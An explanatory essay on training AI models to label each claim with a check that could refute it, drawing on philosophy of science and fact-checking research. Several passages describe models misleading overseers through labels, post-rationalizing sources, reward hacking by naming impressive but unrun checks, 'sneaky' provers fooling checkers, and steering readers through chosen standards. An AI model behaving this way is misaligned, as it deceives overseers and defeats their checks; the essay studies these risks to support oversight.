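# Training AI models to label each claim with the check that could refute it

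## What a label naming the refuting check would contain

Language models answer questions in fluent prose that gives little sign of how well founded each statement is. A figure from an official table, a guess about causes and an opinion can appear in the same paragraph, in the same tone. One proposed remedy is to train models to attach a short note, called a check label, to each claim, meaning each statement that a reader can assess separately. The label names the claim's refuting check, which is a source lookup, observation, computation or experiment whose result could count against the claim. If no such check exists, as for a judgement that something was worth doing, the label is "none".

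The proposal aims to help the overseer, the person or system that decides whether to accept a model's answer. Checking an answer should take less work if it comes with directions for checking it. However, a model that would otherwise have misled people in its answer might learn to mislead them in the labels.

In an invented example, a user asks whether a city's bus fare cut worked. The model answers that average weekday boardings rose from 200,000 in 2023 to 230,000 in 2025, that the January 2024 fare cut caused most of the rise, that boardings will average more than 240,000 in the last quarter of 2027, and that the policy was worth the $30 million a year it cost. The labels for these four claims might look like this.

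| Claim | Refuting check | Result that would refute it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday boardings rose from 200,000 to 230,000 | Look up both years in the transit agency's ridership tables | Either figure differs from the table by more than rounding | Five minutes |
| The fare cut caused most of the rise | Compare with similar cities that kept their fares | Ridership there rose 7.5% or more over the same two years | Several weeks of an analyst's time |
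| Boardings will average more than 240,000 in late 2027 | Look up the agency's figure for that quarter | 240,000 or fewer | Five minutes, but not before early 2028 |
| The policy was worth its cost | None (value judgement) | None | Nothing to run |

(The date of the cut and the $30 million are claims too. In a real answer they would need labels of their own, so even a short paragraph fills up quickly.)

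The 7.5% in the causal label comes from the word "most". Boardings rose by 15%, so if ridership in cities with unchanged fares grew by half of that anyway, the fare cut can account for at most half the rise. Writing the label requires replacing a vague word with a number that somebody could dispute. The time estimates are rough, but it seems realistic that the ridership figure takes minutes to check and the causal claim, which a city council would care about much more, takes weeks.

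The forecast will be easy to check eventually, but it can't be checked now. The rubric that *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) adopts from an earlier benchmark, FactBench, would class it as unverifiable, as it does all statements about the future that lack a condition of the form "if X happens, then Y". A label could instead treat the forecast as checkable and give the date when the result will be known. Whether that helps depends on when the overseer has to decide. For example, a councillor voting on next year's budget can't use a result that arrives in 2028.

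"Worth its cost" can be checked once somebody supplies a standard. Thirty thousand extra boardings on about 250 weekdays a year come to 7.5 million trips, at a cost of $4 each. Arithmetic can therefore refute the claim "worth it, at under $5 per extra trip". The claim would be false if the fare cut had caused only half the rise, because each extra trip would then have cost $8. But ridership data doesn't show why the standard should be $5. Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, makes the same distinction in a corruption case. A citizen can accept a committee's finding that payments bought favourable lease terms and still ask why the threshold for a serious case is $500,000. Jülich argues that the institutions that set the threshold have to defend it, and that the machine should make the choice visible.

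### Three questions about a label

A label can fail in ways that have little to do with one another, and it helps to ask about them separately.

A label should name a check whose failure would count against the claim. Suppose the label on the ridership figure pointed to the city's January 2024 press release announcing the cut. The release cannot contain ridership for 2025, so it could not refute the figure. *LLMpedia* (2026), which tests an encyclopedia written by a language model, instructs its automatic fact-checker to treat a claim as refuted only if a passage contradicts it, and to return "insufficient" if the source doesn't address it. *LLMpedia* warns that without this rule, a naive judge mistakes gaps in the evidence for errors. The causal label has a subtler weakness. If one of the comparison cities opened a rail line in 2024 that fed passengers onto its buses, its growth would reveal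 little about what would have happened without a fare cut, so a "failed" check would not refute the claim.

Someone has to run the check to find out whether the claim passes, and the label is not evidence that anyone has. A false claim can have a good label, and that is where the label is most useful, provided someone runs the check.

*Does the label reflect what the model relied on?* The model may have produced "230,000" from a half-remembered news story in its training data and added the agency's table afterwards because a table looks right next to a number. This is called post-rationalization. Work on citations distinguishes citation support, which is whether the cited passage backs the claim, from citation faithfulness, which is whether the model relied on that passage. Faithfulness matters mainly when the overseer doesn't open the table, because they are then probably reading the label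 as a sign that the model looked. An overseer who opens it and finds 230,000 there has little reason to care where the model got the number. Faithfulness also matters for the causal claim, because checking it takes so much work that the overseer may only ever see the stated reasons.

### How a model would learn to write labels

Developers build a model in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pre-training as feeding the model billions or trillions of pieces of text and other data, from which it learns general patterns. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, and two post-training methods are relevant here.

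In supervised fine-tuning for check labels, people would write example questions with properly labelled answers, and training would adjust the model's weights, its internal numbers, until its output resembled theirs. Imitation teaches a format well, but it is less clear that it teaches the model to find a real check, since a label can look like a good one without naming a check that works. The format may not need training. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), a paper on how AI memory systems should record the standing of what they store, points to constrained decoding, in which software imposes a grammar on the model's output as it is generated. A developer could use that to require a filled label slot for every claim, but finding a real check to put there would still be the hard part.

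Reinforcement learning trains a model by reward, and the reward is a score from a grader, which can be a model, a program or a person. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to a service that the company is winding down, describes the process. For each question, the model writes several answers, the grader scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's graders return a number from 0 to 1. They can be text matches, short programs or other language models, and developers can combine them. In the guide's worked example, a model learns to answer questions about a company's security policy. Half the score comes from matching the correct verdict and half from another model's opinion of the explanation. A model that never succeeds at a task learns nothing this way, so training on examples would probably have to come first.

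For the bus answer, a grader could look up the ridership figure in seconds. It could not wait until 2028 to check the forecast, and weeks of analysis would be too expensive to repeat for several sampled answers to each of thousands of questions. When the grader can't run a check, it would have to score how good the check *looks*. That allows reward hacking, in which a model scores well with the grader while failing at what the score was meant to measure. For example, a model might learn to name impressive checks that nobody will ever run.

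Graders and overseers do similar work, but a grader works during training and may have the correct answer, while an overseer works afterwards and usually has only the model's answer and its labels.

### Where the idea comes from

*Explicit, Not Longer* reports, from the linguist Alexandra Aikhenvald's work, that grammar in a large class of languages requires speakers to label whether they saw a thing, inferred it or heard it from someone else. In English the label is optional, so it is easily lost when someone summarises.

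The practical motive is newer and comes from research agents, models that search the literature and write reports with little supervision. An agent can produce a fluent report in minutes. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that the hard part for the reader is then tracing which passage supports which sentence. They want developers to measure how much effort an audit takes, how much of the report is linked to evidence, and how sound those links are. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts a coarser version, in which whole documents carry a checklist of properties that models have verified. Forethought's *Design Sketches* include a broader one, a tool that would let anyone look up where a claim came from and how robust it is.

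Raymond Arnold's 2026 post *Designing AI factual claims for "easy verification"* describes what the reader would see. Chatbots already add small citation links, but Arnold thinks people very rarely open them. In his design, the model finds a primary source and answers with an exact quotation, long enough to be understood in context, and its author's name. One click expands the quotation into the full document. A fast, simple AI checks that the wording matches the source, which requires no judgement, and the system labels the model's own inferences to distinguish them from the source material. When the stakes are higher, a smarter AI also searches for corroborating or disproving evidence.

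Arnold has built a working part of this, a set of instructions that makes Anthropic's Claude lead with quotations. One commenter objected that the method only suits facts already written down at the right level, and Arnold conceded that people mostly want these models to explain and synthesise. He proposes letting the model synthesise and then checking each resulting claim against the sources. In the bus case, this would work very well for the ridership figure. The causal claim would be accurately labelled "inference", but the label would not tell the reader what to look at to check it. The search for disproving evidence comes closest to a refuting check, but a second system does the searching, and the answering model never has to name what would prove it wrong.

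*Substrate-Provenance Annotation Grammar for Large-Language-Model Output* (Morrison, 2026) proposes a more formal scheme. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a "work in progress" that one person submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It has no formal standing there and expires on 10 February 2027. The draft attaches a label to each assertion, giving the text covered, the kind of source that backed the assertion and, optionally, an identifier and a time for repeating the lookup. The kinds of source come from a closed list, mostly things a programmer would use, such as the contents of a file or the history of a code repository. Morrison closed the list so that a model could not invent a flattering source type. An assertion that no listed source backed is labelled "unverified-inference", and another label marks evidence that has gone out of date.

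According to the draft, a model can fabricate such a label, so software receiving the answer must not treat it as evidence that the lookup happened. The draft suggests requiring three different kinds of source and repeating each lookup independently before taking an action with outside effects. These labels also record what supported a statement, whereas a check label names what could refute it. The causal claim and the forecast about the buses would both be labelled "unverified-inference". The value judgement would get no label, because the draft covers only claims that can be true or false.

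The closest match to a refuting check for every claim is *Falsifier-Driven AI Decisions* (hexisteme, 2026), a pseudonymous developer's note and a much weaker source. hexisteme borrows Karl Popper's idea that a scientific claim must be open to refutation, and bars AI agents from basing a decision on a claim unless it comes with a condition that would prove it false, a measurable threshold and a date for checking. The rule can fail if nobody checks the conditions, which hexisteme admits are then "just good intentions". In the developer's own log, outcomes came back at a rate of 3.6%, against a target of more than 70%. These are one person's figures from one system. The rule governs what agents may act on and involves no training.

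Nobody appears to have trained a model on the whole scheme. Searches of preprints and the wider web in early December 2026 found none, though a company could have an undisclosed one. The closest existing training method is probably *GenProve* (2026), which teaches a model to mark whether its text quotes, compresses or infers from retrieved documents. The model cannot produce a valid label if those documents contain nothing relevant, so it cannot label a forecast that isn't based on a document. DeepMind's earlier GopherCite learned to support its answers with quotations.

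Other work trains models directly to produce checkable answers. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model for correct maths solutions that a small checking model would accept, and trained a "sneaky" version to write wrong solutions that the same checker would accept. As training went on, people working under a time limit became better at judging the honest solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. The training also reduced accuracy, a loss called the "legibility tax". On grade-school problems, the checkable model reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be right.

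Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check. Accuracy was 56.9%, against 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for their version of the older method. They ran no tests with people. A developer could likewise have one model answer and another write the check labels. But Kim and Lee count a rewrite as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, so the second model could give a tidier argument than the one the solver used.

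## Which statements a check can refute, and where value judgements fall

The proposal draws on Karl Popper's idea of refutation, which he applied to scientific theories. Most scientific theories are universal, meaning they cover every case of some kind, anywhere and at any time. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the first chapter of a book he wrote in 1934, Popper points out that no number of white swans justifies the conclusion that all swans are white, but one black swan contradicts it. Observation can therefore refute a universal statement by ordinary deductive logic, but can never prove one. Popper based his definition of empirical science on this asymmetry. Under his definition, a theory belongs to science only if experience could refute it, a property called falsifiability.

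"Every city that cuts its bus fares gains riders" is a universal claim, and its label is easy to write: find a city that cut its fares and didn't gain riders. A hundred cities that did gain riders wouldn't prove the claim, because the next one might not.

By contrast, one example can prove a claim that something exists, but an open-ended search can't refute it. An example of "Some city has cut its fares and lost riders" might be in a city that nobody has checked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* uses unicorns to show that failing to see something in one place doesn't mean there are none elsewhere. A strict reading of the proposal would give such a claim the label "none", the same as a value judgement, even though one good example would prove it. One fix is to let the label name what would prove the claim. Another is to limit the claim to cases that can all be checked.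 For example, checking ten cities could refute "One of the state's ten largest cities cut its fares and lost riders between 2015 and 2025".

Most claims in everyday answers already have such limits. The ridership figure covers one city and two years, so the same table can support or contradict it.

Some sentences have no refuting check because they rule nothing out. Popper's example is "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow", and he held that the more a statement prohibits, the more information it gives about the world. A chatbot might similarly write "the fare cut may have contributed to the rise, though other factors could also have played a part", which no ridership data could contradict. In training, a grader that only penalised failed checks would reward a model for replacing refutable claims with sentences like this.

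The label "none" is too coarse on its own. It could mean that the sentence is too vague to be wrong, that only an example could settle it, or that it depends on somebody's values, and the reader should respond differently in each case.

### What a failed check counts against

Looking up a figure in a table tests the claim together with the assumption that the table is complete. Suppose the model gave 230,000 weekday boardings for 2025, and the overseer finds 215,000 in the transit agency's table. The mismatch might not refute the claim, because the table may leave out routes run by a private contractor that the model's figure includes.

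The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, in the early 1900s, that physicists are always in this position. Newton held that light consists of tiny projectiles, and his followers deduced that it travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water. According to Duhem, this showed that something in Newton's system was wrong, but not that the projectiles were. The prediction also depended on assumptions about how matter attracts and repels the projectiles, and the mistake could have been there. Duhem thought that physicists who cared enough could have built a projectile theory to fit Foucault's result. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient without taking them apart, rather than a watchmaker, who can examine each wheel separately.

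The logic is short. Let C be the claim, let A₁, A₂ and so on be the background assumptions, and suppose that together they imply a result R. If R doesn't appear, at least one of them is false:

(C and A₁ and A₂ … and Aₙ) → R; not R; therefore not (C and A₁ and A₂ … and Aₙ).

Nothing in the logic picks out C.

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), W. V. Quine extended the argument from physics to all knowledge, including mathematics and logic. He held that people can test statements against experience "only as a corporate body", and that they can keep any statement, whatever they observe, by changing enough of the others. Gillies distinguishes Duhem's thesis from Quine's and suggests reserving the name "Duhem-Quine thesis" for a combination of the two.

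Quine's version is awkward for the proposal because he calls it a dogma to suppose that a statement can be confirmed or disconfirmed in isolation, and a scheme that attaches a separate check to every claim seems to suppose just that. However, Quine also allowed that some statements have much closer ties than others to particular experiences, and a ridership figure's tie to a published table is about as close as such ties get. Someone auditing a report can't realistically use his more extreme ways of saving a statement, such as pleading hallucination. Larry Laudan, in a reply included in the anthology that reprints Duhem's chapter, argues that claims of this sort are either true but harmless or dramatic and false.

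Duhem's narrower point still applies, so an accurate label has to include the assumptions behind the check. For the ridership figure, the important one might be that the agency counted passengers the same way in both years. If it installed automatic counters in 2024 and the drivers' old tallies had missed people, the tables would show a rise even if no more people took the bus, and the false claim would pass its check.

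Nobody can list every assumption, and a longer list provides more excuses if the check fails. A reasonable rule would be to list an assumption if an informed person might doubt it and if its failure would change the verdict. Popper accepted that a determined defender can always explain away a refutation by adding a new hypothesis or adjusting a definition, but he argued that scientific method should forbid this. Labels could help because the model writes them before anybody runs the check, which makes it harder to blame a failure on an assumption the model didn't list.

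### Claims that are hard to check

A claim can be refutable in principle even if the reader can't get the evidence needed to check it. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores misinformation written by language models on how checkable it looks and, separately, on how much work it would take to check. Some of the fabricated claims cited real institutions, and an AI fact-checker could not verify them without experts or non-public data. A check label could have the same problem if it referred to, say, an unpublished passenger survey, so it should include who has access to the evidence.

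Negative claims are easier to refute than to support. A short quotation can't support "no other city in the state cut its fares in 2024" unless some document happens to say so, but finding one other city that did would refute it. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022), the GopherCite paper, gives the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. A usable label for the fares claim would give the list to check, such as the state's register of transit agencies, and how much of it the model had searched.

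"There is no evidence that fare cuts reduce car traffic" may mean that researchers looked for an effect and didn't find one, or that nobody has looked. A city council should react differently to the two, so the label should distinguish them by listing the searches the model made and any studies it found.

Statistical claims need a rule for deciding when a result is too far off. Suppose the model adds that 40% of the new riders used to drive. Questioning every new rider would settle this by counting, but a survey would more likely use a sample. A sample can't strictly contradict the claim, because an unlucky draw could contain almost any share of former drivers. For a random sample of 400, the label might include the rule "reject if the share is below 35% or above 45%". This rule would wrongly reject a true 40% about 4% of the time. If the real share were one third, it would reject the claim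 about three times in four. A larger sample would make errors less likely but cost more. If the label just named "a survey of riders", the overseer would have to choose the cut-off after seeing the result, when they may already want a particular answer.

Checking the causal claim about the buses against the agency's monthly figures is much quicker than comparing the city with others. If boardings, adjusted for the season, had already reached 215,000 by December 2023, then half of the rise came before the fare cut, and the cut can't have caused most of it. (This assumes that the earlier gain would have lasted without the fare cut, so Duhem's problem applies here too.) Passing this check would prove little, because petrol prices might have jumped in the same month as the fare cut. But the check takes five minutes and could refute the claim, so a good label would list it first and the comparison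 with other cities second.

Checking a forecast with a number and a date only requires waiting, but a probability is harder to check. If the model gives a 70% chance that boardings will pass 240,000 in late 2027, neither outcome refutes it. About 70 in a hundred such forecasts should come true, and if only 50 did, the model's 70% would be hard to defend. The label for a probability should therefore point to how often the model's earlier forecasts of the same kind came true. This tests the forecaster more than the forecast, but a councillor who has to vote before 2028 can use it now.

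Counterfactual claims describe something that never happened. "Without the fare cut, boardings would have stayed near 200,000" restates the causal claim, since the effect of the cut is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The same comparison with other cities can check both. "If the city had built a tram line in 2015, it would have more riders today" is harder to check. A model would probably infer this from a general belief about cities that built tram lines. Evidence can refute the general belief, but the claim about this city might still be true. The best available label would give the general claim with its own check, and mark the step from there to this city as an inference that nobody can test directly.

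Finally, a model can make claims about its own reasoning. "I took the figure from the agency's table" can be refuted if the system logs which pages the model opened and the table isn't among them. Finding the table in the log doesn't prove that the model used it. "I gave most weight to the comparison with similar cities" describes what happened inside the model, and the reader has nothing to check it against. Citations don't solve this, because the quoted evidence may not be the reason the model made the claim, and Menick and colleagues state that their method isn't designed to guarantee that it is. Researchers can alter a source and see whether the answer changes, but an overseer with a single answer is unlikely to do so. The label should point to the log when the log can refute the claim, and otherwise indicate that the reader has no check.

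### Why value judgements have no check of their own

David Hume gave the classic argument in the eighteenth century. He wrote that if you examine a wilful murder from every side, you will find passions, motives and thoughts, and a feeling of disapproval in yourself, but no further fact that is its wickedness. He also complained that writers on morality move from what *is* the case to what *ought* to be without explaining the step. In the bus example, no list of facts about ridership and budgets implies that the city ought to have cut fares without an added premise about what is worth paying for.

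In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer drew a much stronger conclusion. He held that a sentence makes a factual statement, for a given person, only if that person knows which observations would lead them to accept or reject it. Moral judgements could meet this criterion if "right" just meant "generally approved of" or "producing the most happiness". Ayer rejected such definitions because people can say, without contradicting themselves, that something generally approved of is wrong, or that the action producing the most happiness is. He also rejected the appeal to moral intuition, because intuitions conflict and no test can decide between them.

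That left him with the view that "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states nothing beyond "You stole that money". Adding "wrongly" is like saying the second sentence in a tone of horror. On this view, moral judgements express feelings and are neither true nor false, so they are unverifiable for the same reason that a cry of pain is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Alfred Jules Ayer*, he never abandoned this theory.

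Moral realists think some moral statements are true whatever anyone feels about them. A realist can agree with Ayer that no observation would refute "slavery was wrong" and still hold that it is true. Ayer calls one such position "absolutist" and concedes that accepting it would undermine his main argument. His case against it therefore depends heavily on his criterion. The usual objection to the criterion is that it fails its own test, because no observation would lead anyone to accept or reject it. Ayer could present it as a convention about how to use the word "factual", but then a realist can reject the convention.

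Popper wrote that falsifiability draws a line "inside meaningful language, not around it", so an unfalsifiable statement can still make sense. He also admitted that his own value judgements guided where he drew the line. The demand that every claim come with a check that could refute it is itself a value judgement, and under the proposal it would be labelled "none".

The proposal doesn't have to settle the dispute between Ayer and the realists, but its wording could easily favour one side by accident. Both sides can accept "No observation settles this unless a standard is given". "Just an opinion" is roughly Ayer's view. "Unverifiable" is accurate in his technical sense but misleading in practice, because people also use the word for rumours. A reader who saw it on both "slavery was wrong" and an anonymous story about the mayor's finances might reasonably conclude that the two were equally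 doubtful.

Hilary Putnam raised a deeper objection by denying that statements divide neatly into facts and values. His best-known example is the word "cruel". A historian who writes that a ruler's cruelty provoked a revolt is describing something with causes and effects, but calling somebody cruel normally also condemns them. Defenders of the division reply that "cruel" combines a description, such as "causes great suffering", with disapproval. Putnam answered that nobody can spell out the descriptive part without relying on the moral understanding it was supposed to leave out. For example, "causes great suffering" also describes surgeons before anaesthesia, who weren't being cruel.

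Suppose a model writes that the city's ticket inspectors treated passengers cruelly. Video of the inspectors patiently helping people to buy tickets would count against the claim, so "none" would be the wrong label. But two people could watch the same video of a rough encounter and disagree about whether it was cruel. The label should therefore name the video and add that "cruelly" involves a judgement. "Affordable", "safe" and "efficient" also mix fact and value, and they are common in answers about policy. Whatever one thinks of Putnam's philosophy, a scheme that sorts every claim into either "checkable" or "value judgement" will misfile many of these, even if annotators agree on the sorting.

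### Splitting "the policy was worth its cost"

The label "none (value judgement)" is correct for this claim about the fare cut, but it leaves out most of what a councillor would want to know.

Suppose the city's transport plan sets the standard at under $5 per extra trip. To meet it, $30 million a year has to buy more than 6 million extra trips, or more than 24,000 a day over 250 weekdays. That is more than 80% of the rise of 30,000. The judgement then splits into parts with quite different labels.

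| Part of the judgement | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The fare cut cost $30 million a year | A different figure in the city's accounts |
| Weekday boardings rose by 30,000 | A different figure in the agency's ridership tables |
| The cut caused more than 80% of the rise | Ridership in similar cities that kept their fares rose by 3% or more |
| Each extra boarding was an extra trip | A passenger survey showing that many of the extra boardings were changes between buses |
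| The city's standard is $5 per extra trip | A different figure, or none, in the transport plan |
| That standard is the right one | None (value judgement) |

Five of the six parts have a check that could refute them. Splitting the answer also shows, as the original wording did not, that the causal claim could be true and the policy still fail the city's standard. The claim was only that the fare cut caused *most* of the rise. Suppose ridership in the comparison cities grew by 5%, below the 7.5% that would refute the claim. Then 10,000 of the extra boardings would have happened without the cut, and the cut produced the other 20,000. That is 5 million trips a year at $6 each, which fails the standard.

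Ayer thought that when people seem to argue about values they are really arguing about facts, and that they can argue about moral questions only if they already share some system of values. He probably overstated this, but it fits many disputes over policy. Suppose two councillors both accept the $5 standard, but one thinks the fare cut caused the whole rise, which means it cost $4 per trip, and the other thinks it caused half, which means it cost $8. A bare "value judgement" label would suggest that they have different values and might as well stop talking, when a few weeks of analysis could settle the matter.

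Other disagreements would remain after the analysis. If most of the $30 million is fare revenue the city gave up, most of it stayed with people who would have taken the bus anyway. The $5 standard counts that money as a cost of attracting new riders, but a councillor who wants to help poorer households may see it as the policy's main benefit. Facts such as riders' incomes still bear on her view, but no ridership table will show how much weight to give their savings relative to a new trip.

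Even this last part is open to some challenge. Ayer allowed that you can argue with someone by showing that a particular case falls under principles they already hold. If a councillor voted last year for a rail subsidy that cost $7 per extra trip, colleagues can ask why $6 is too much for buses, and the council's minutes would show how she voted. An overseer could similarly ask a model about the rail subsidy in a separate conversation and compare the standards it applies to the two subsidies.

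The split gives the model a new way to steer the reader, through its choice of standard. The policy cost $6 per extra bus trip, so the model could make it look good with a standard of $7 or bad with a standard of $5, and every factual label would be accurate either way. Taking the standard from the city's plan helps if there is a plan. Otherwise, the model could avoid choosing a standard by saying where the verdict changes. On these figures, the policy was worth its cost to anyone who would pay more than $6 for an extra bus trip and counts nothing else as a benefit.

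## Annotation studies of splitting text into claims and sorting the checkable ones

Splitting "the policy was worth its cost" into six parts takes some thought, and the proposal would require a model to split everything it writes. The best evidence on how well this works comes from automated fact-checking, where researchers build tools that split a finished answer into claims (known as claim decomposition) and search for evidence on each one. These tools usually work on text that another model wrote, and they search for support more than for refutation. The evidence therefore covers splitting and sorting claims fairly well, but it doesn't show whether a model can name a good check.

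### From one sentence to separate claims

Suppose the answer about the buses includes this sentence: "Its weekday boardings rose 15% from 2023 to 2025, the fastest growth among the state's ten largest bus networks, which is an impressive result."

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe a tool called Claimify that would process this sentence in stages, with a language model making the decisions. In the selection stage, the model decides whether the sentence contains anything checkable and cuts the rest, so "which is an impressive result" goes. (A fact-checker can throw opinions away. A model that writes check labels has to keep them and label them "none".)

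Next, the model looks for ambiguity. "Its" is unclear alone, but if the previous sentence is about the city's bus network, readers would agree on the meaning, so the model fills it in. If a sentence says that AI advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at two companies, the context may not show whether AI advanced both at each company. When readers probably wouldn't agree on one reading, Claimify extracts nothing from the sentence, even if other parts of it are clear. A model labelling its own answer can do better by rewriting the sentence.

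Finally, the model splits the sentence and restores the context each claim needs to stand alone, putting square brackets around words it inferred. The table shows a good and a bad split of the bus sentence.

| Part of the sentence | Good split | Bad split |
|---|---|---|
| The rise | Weekday boardings on the city's buses rose 15% from 2023 to 2025 | Weekday boardings rose 15% |
| The ranking | From 2023 to 2025, weekday boardings grew faster on the city's buses than on the rest of the state's ten largest bus networks | The city's buses had the fastest growth of any bus network in the state |
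| The opinion | Set aside as a value judgement | The growth is impressive |

Now suppose a small town in the same state went from 500 weekday boardings to 700, a rise of 40%. The original sentence is still true, because the town's network isn't one of the ten largest. But the ranking in the bad split is false, and an overseer who checked it would find an error that isn't in the answer. Dropping the dates can instead hide an error. If the answer had wrongly said that boardings rose 15% by 2024, the 2025 table would still support the bare claim "weekday boardings rose 15%."

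Researchers call restoring a claim's missing context "decontextualization". *DnDScore* (2024) lists four kinds of edit: replacing pronouns and partial names, removing linking words such as "however", adding a phrase that sets the scope, and adding background. Real claims often need such edits. For example, *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of claims that fact-checkers investigated, includes the statement that Israel had already vaccinated half its population, which nobody can check without knowing when the speaker made it.

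How much context to add is less obvious. When people rewrote sentences for *Decontextualization* (2021), they sometimes disagreed about what information was missing, and even about whether a sentence could stand alone. *Molecular Facts* (2024) proposes adding only enough context to give a claim a single meaning. Changing "Ann Jansson" to "Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer" identifies her, but it also gives the checker another fact to verify. *TriQua* (2026) keeps times, places, conditions and the baseline of a comparison attached to the main fact as qualifiers. The bad split was wrong because it dropped such a qualifier, "among the state's ten largest".

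Splitting can also destroy the link between two claims. Splitting "Ridership rose because fares fell" into "ridership rose" and "fares fell" produces two claims that are easy to check but loses the causal claim. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* by making the model list causes, comparisons, negations and other relations before it splits anything. This step seems essential for check labels, since the city council cares most about the causal claim.

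### From biographies to mixed text

*FActScore* (2023) set the pattern for much of this work. It splits a model's answer into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and compares each one with a source such as Wikipedia. The score for an answer y is

f(y) = (atomic facts in y that the source supports) ÷ (all atomic facts in y),

and a model's score is the average over the questions it answers. The score ignores what an answer leaves out, so two safe facts beat twenty facts with one mistake.

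According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, the method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions are reasonable for a birthplace, but in the bus answer they would give the ridership figure the same weight as the claim about what caused the rise. People could also easily dispute whether a comparison with other cities supports that causal claim.

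SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and added steps to fix vague references and remove irrelevant claims. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that SAFE still tried to check nearly everything. SAFE extracted claims such as "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number", and it turned one phrase about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims, which makes one mistake count several times.

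Song and colleagues' own method, VeriScore, drops the assumption that every claim is verifiable. It extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it, and ignores advice, fiction and opinion. Three raters compared its output with SAFE's on 120 texts, from Wikipedia articles to short stories, and judged which list had more verifiable and less unverifiable content. They chose VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. VeriScore found about 2.3 verifiable claims per sentence when models continued passages from non-fiction books, but only 0.03 when they wrote stories.

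A verifiable claim may still be hard to settle. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 extracted claims with up to ten search results each. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and left 42% undecided. Some undecided claims were too general, such as one about "a systematic review" that didn't identify the review. VeriScore merges "contradicted" and "undecided" into "unsupported". Merging them may be fine for scoring a model, but a check label depends on the difference between them.

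### Measuring the quality of a split

Metropolitansky and Larson measure three properties, and the bad split of the bus sentence fails all three. *Entailment* means that the claims must be true if the original text is true, which rules out "the fastest growth of any bus network in the state". *Coverage* means that the claims include everything verifiable and nothing unverifiable, which rules out "the growth is impressive". *Decontextualization* means that each claim can be understood on its own, which rules out "weekday boardings rose 15%" because it lacks the place and the dates.

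One study tested several tools, all running on GPT-4o, on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. Three annotators had marked which sentences contained a factual claim.

| Tool | Extracted claims that the text entails | Sentences with a claim where the tool found one | Sentences without a claim where the tool extracted nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 96.6% | 99.5% | 6.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
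| Claimify | 99.0% | 93.9% | 88.3% |

SAFE extracts something from almost every sentence, while VeriScore misses about a third of the sentences with claims. Claimify best balances extracting too much against extracting too little. However, one of its authors was among the annotators and settled most of their disagreements, so the standard probably favours Claimify's idea of a claim.

To test whether a claim has enough context to stand alone (decontextualization), Metropolitansky and Larson write a second version with as much context as possible, search for evidence on both, and see whether the verdict changes. They consider people's judgements of this too subjective. Their example is the claim "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. The claim seems complete, but a search might find that he opposes healthcare regulation, which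 would wrongly count against the sentence. With Google Search, the verdict changed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims, and the other tools did slightly worse. An overseer following a label could therefore check the wrong evidence even when the claim looks complete.

They leave out the size of the claims, which other researchers measure. "California and New York banned plastic bags" splits into two claims, but it could be split further, into claims as small as "California exists". Magomere and colleagues' trained model produced about 8 claims per input on average, against 23 for a FActScore-style splitter and fewer than 2 for another method. It also had the best verification score, 71.8 out of 100 against about 66 for each of the others, although the systems differed in other ways too.

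Very fine splits can make a checker more likely to reject a true passage. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects one true claim in 20 and accepts a passage only if it accepts every claim. If the errors are independent, it accepts a true passage split into 8 claims 66% of the time (0.95⁸), and one split into 23 claims 31% of the time. The overseer would also have to read 23 labels instead of 8.

### How far people agree about what is checkable

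Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which correct for lucky matches:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two annotators each call half the claims checkable, they would agree half the time by guessing, so 80% raw agreement gives a score of 0.6.

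The largest of these studies is Metropolitansky and Larson's, with 6,490 sentences. Their annotators, who all knew the field, worked from written guidelines and did two practice rounds, discussing their disagreements after each. Alpha rose from 0.44 in the first round to 0.54 in the second and 0.72 on the remaining data, so a team without the practice would probably do worse. Since about 63% of the sentences contained a claim, 0.72 means that two annotators disagreed on roughly one sentence in eight. Most of the disagreement was on sentences they found difficult, as alpha was 0.86 on the 82% of sentences where both felt confident. Their task was also easier than assigning check labels, because they only had to say whether a sentence contained *any* checkable claim.

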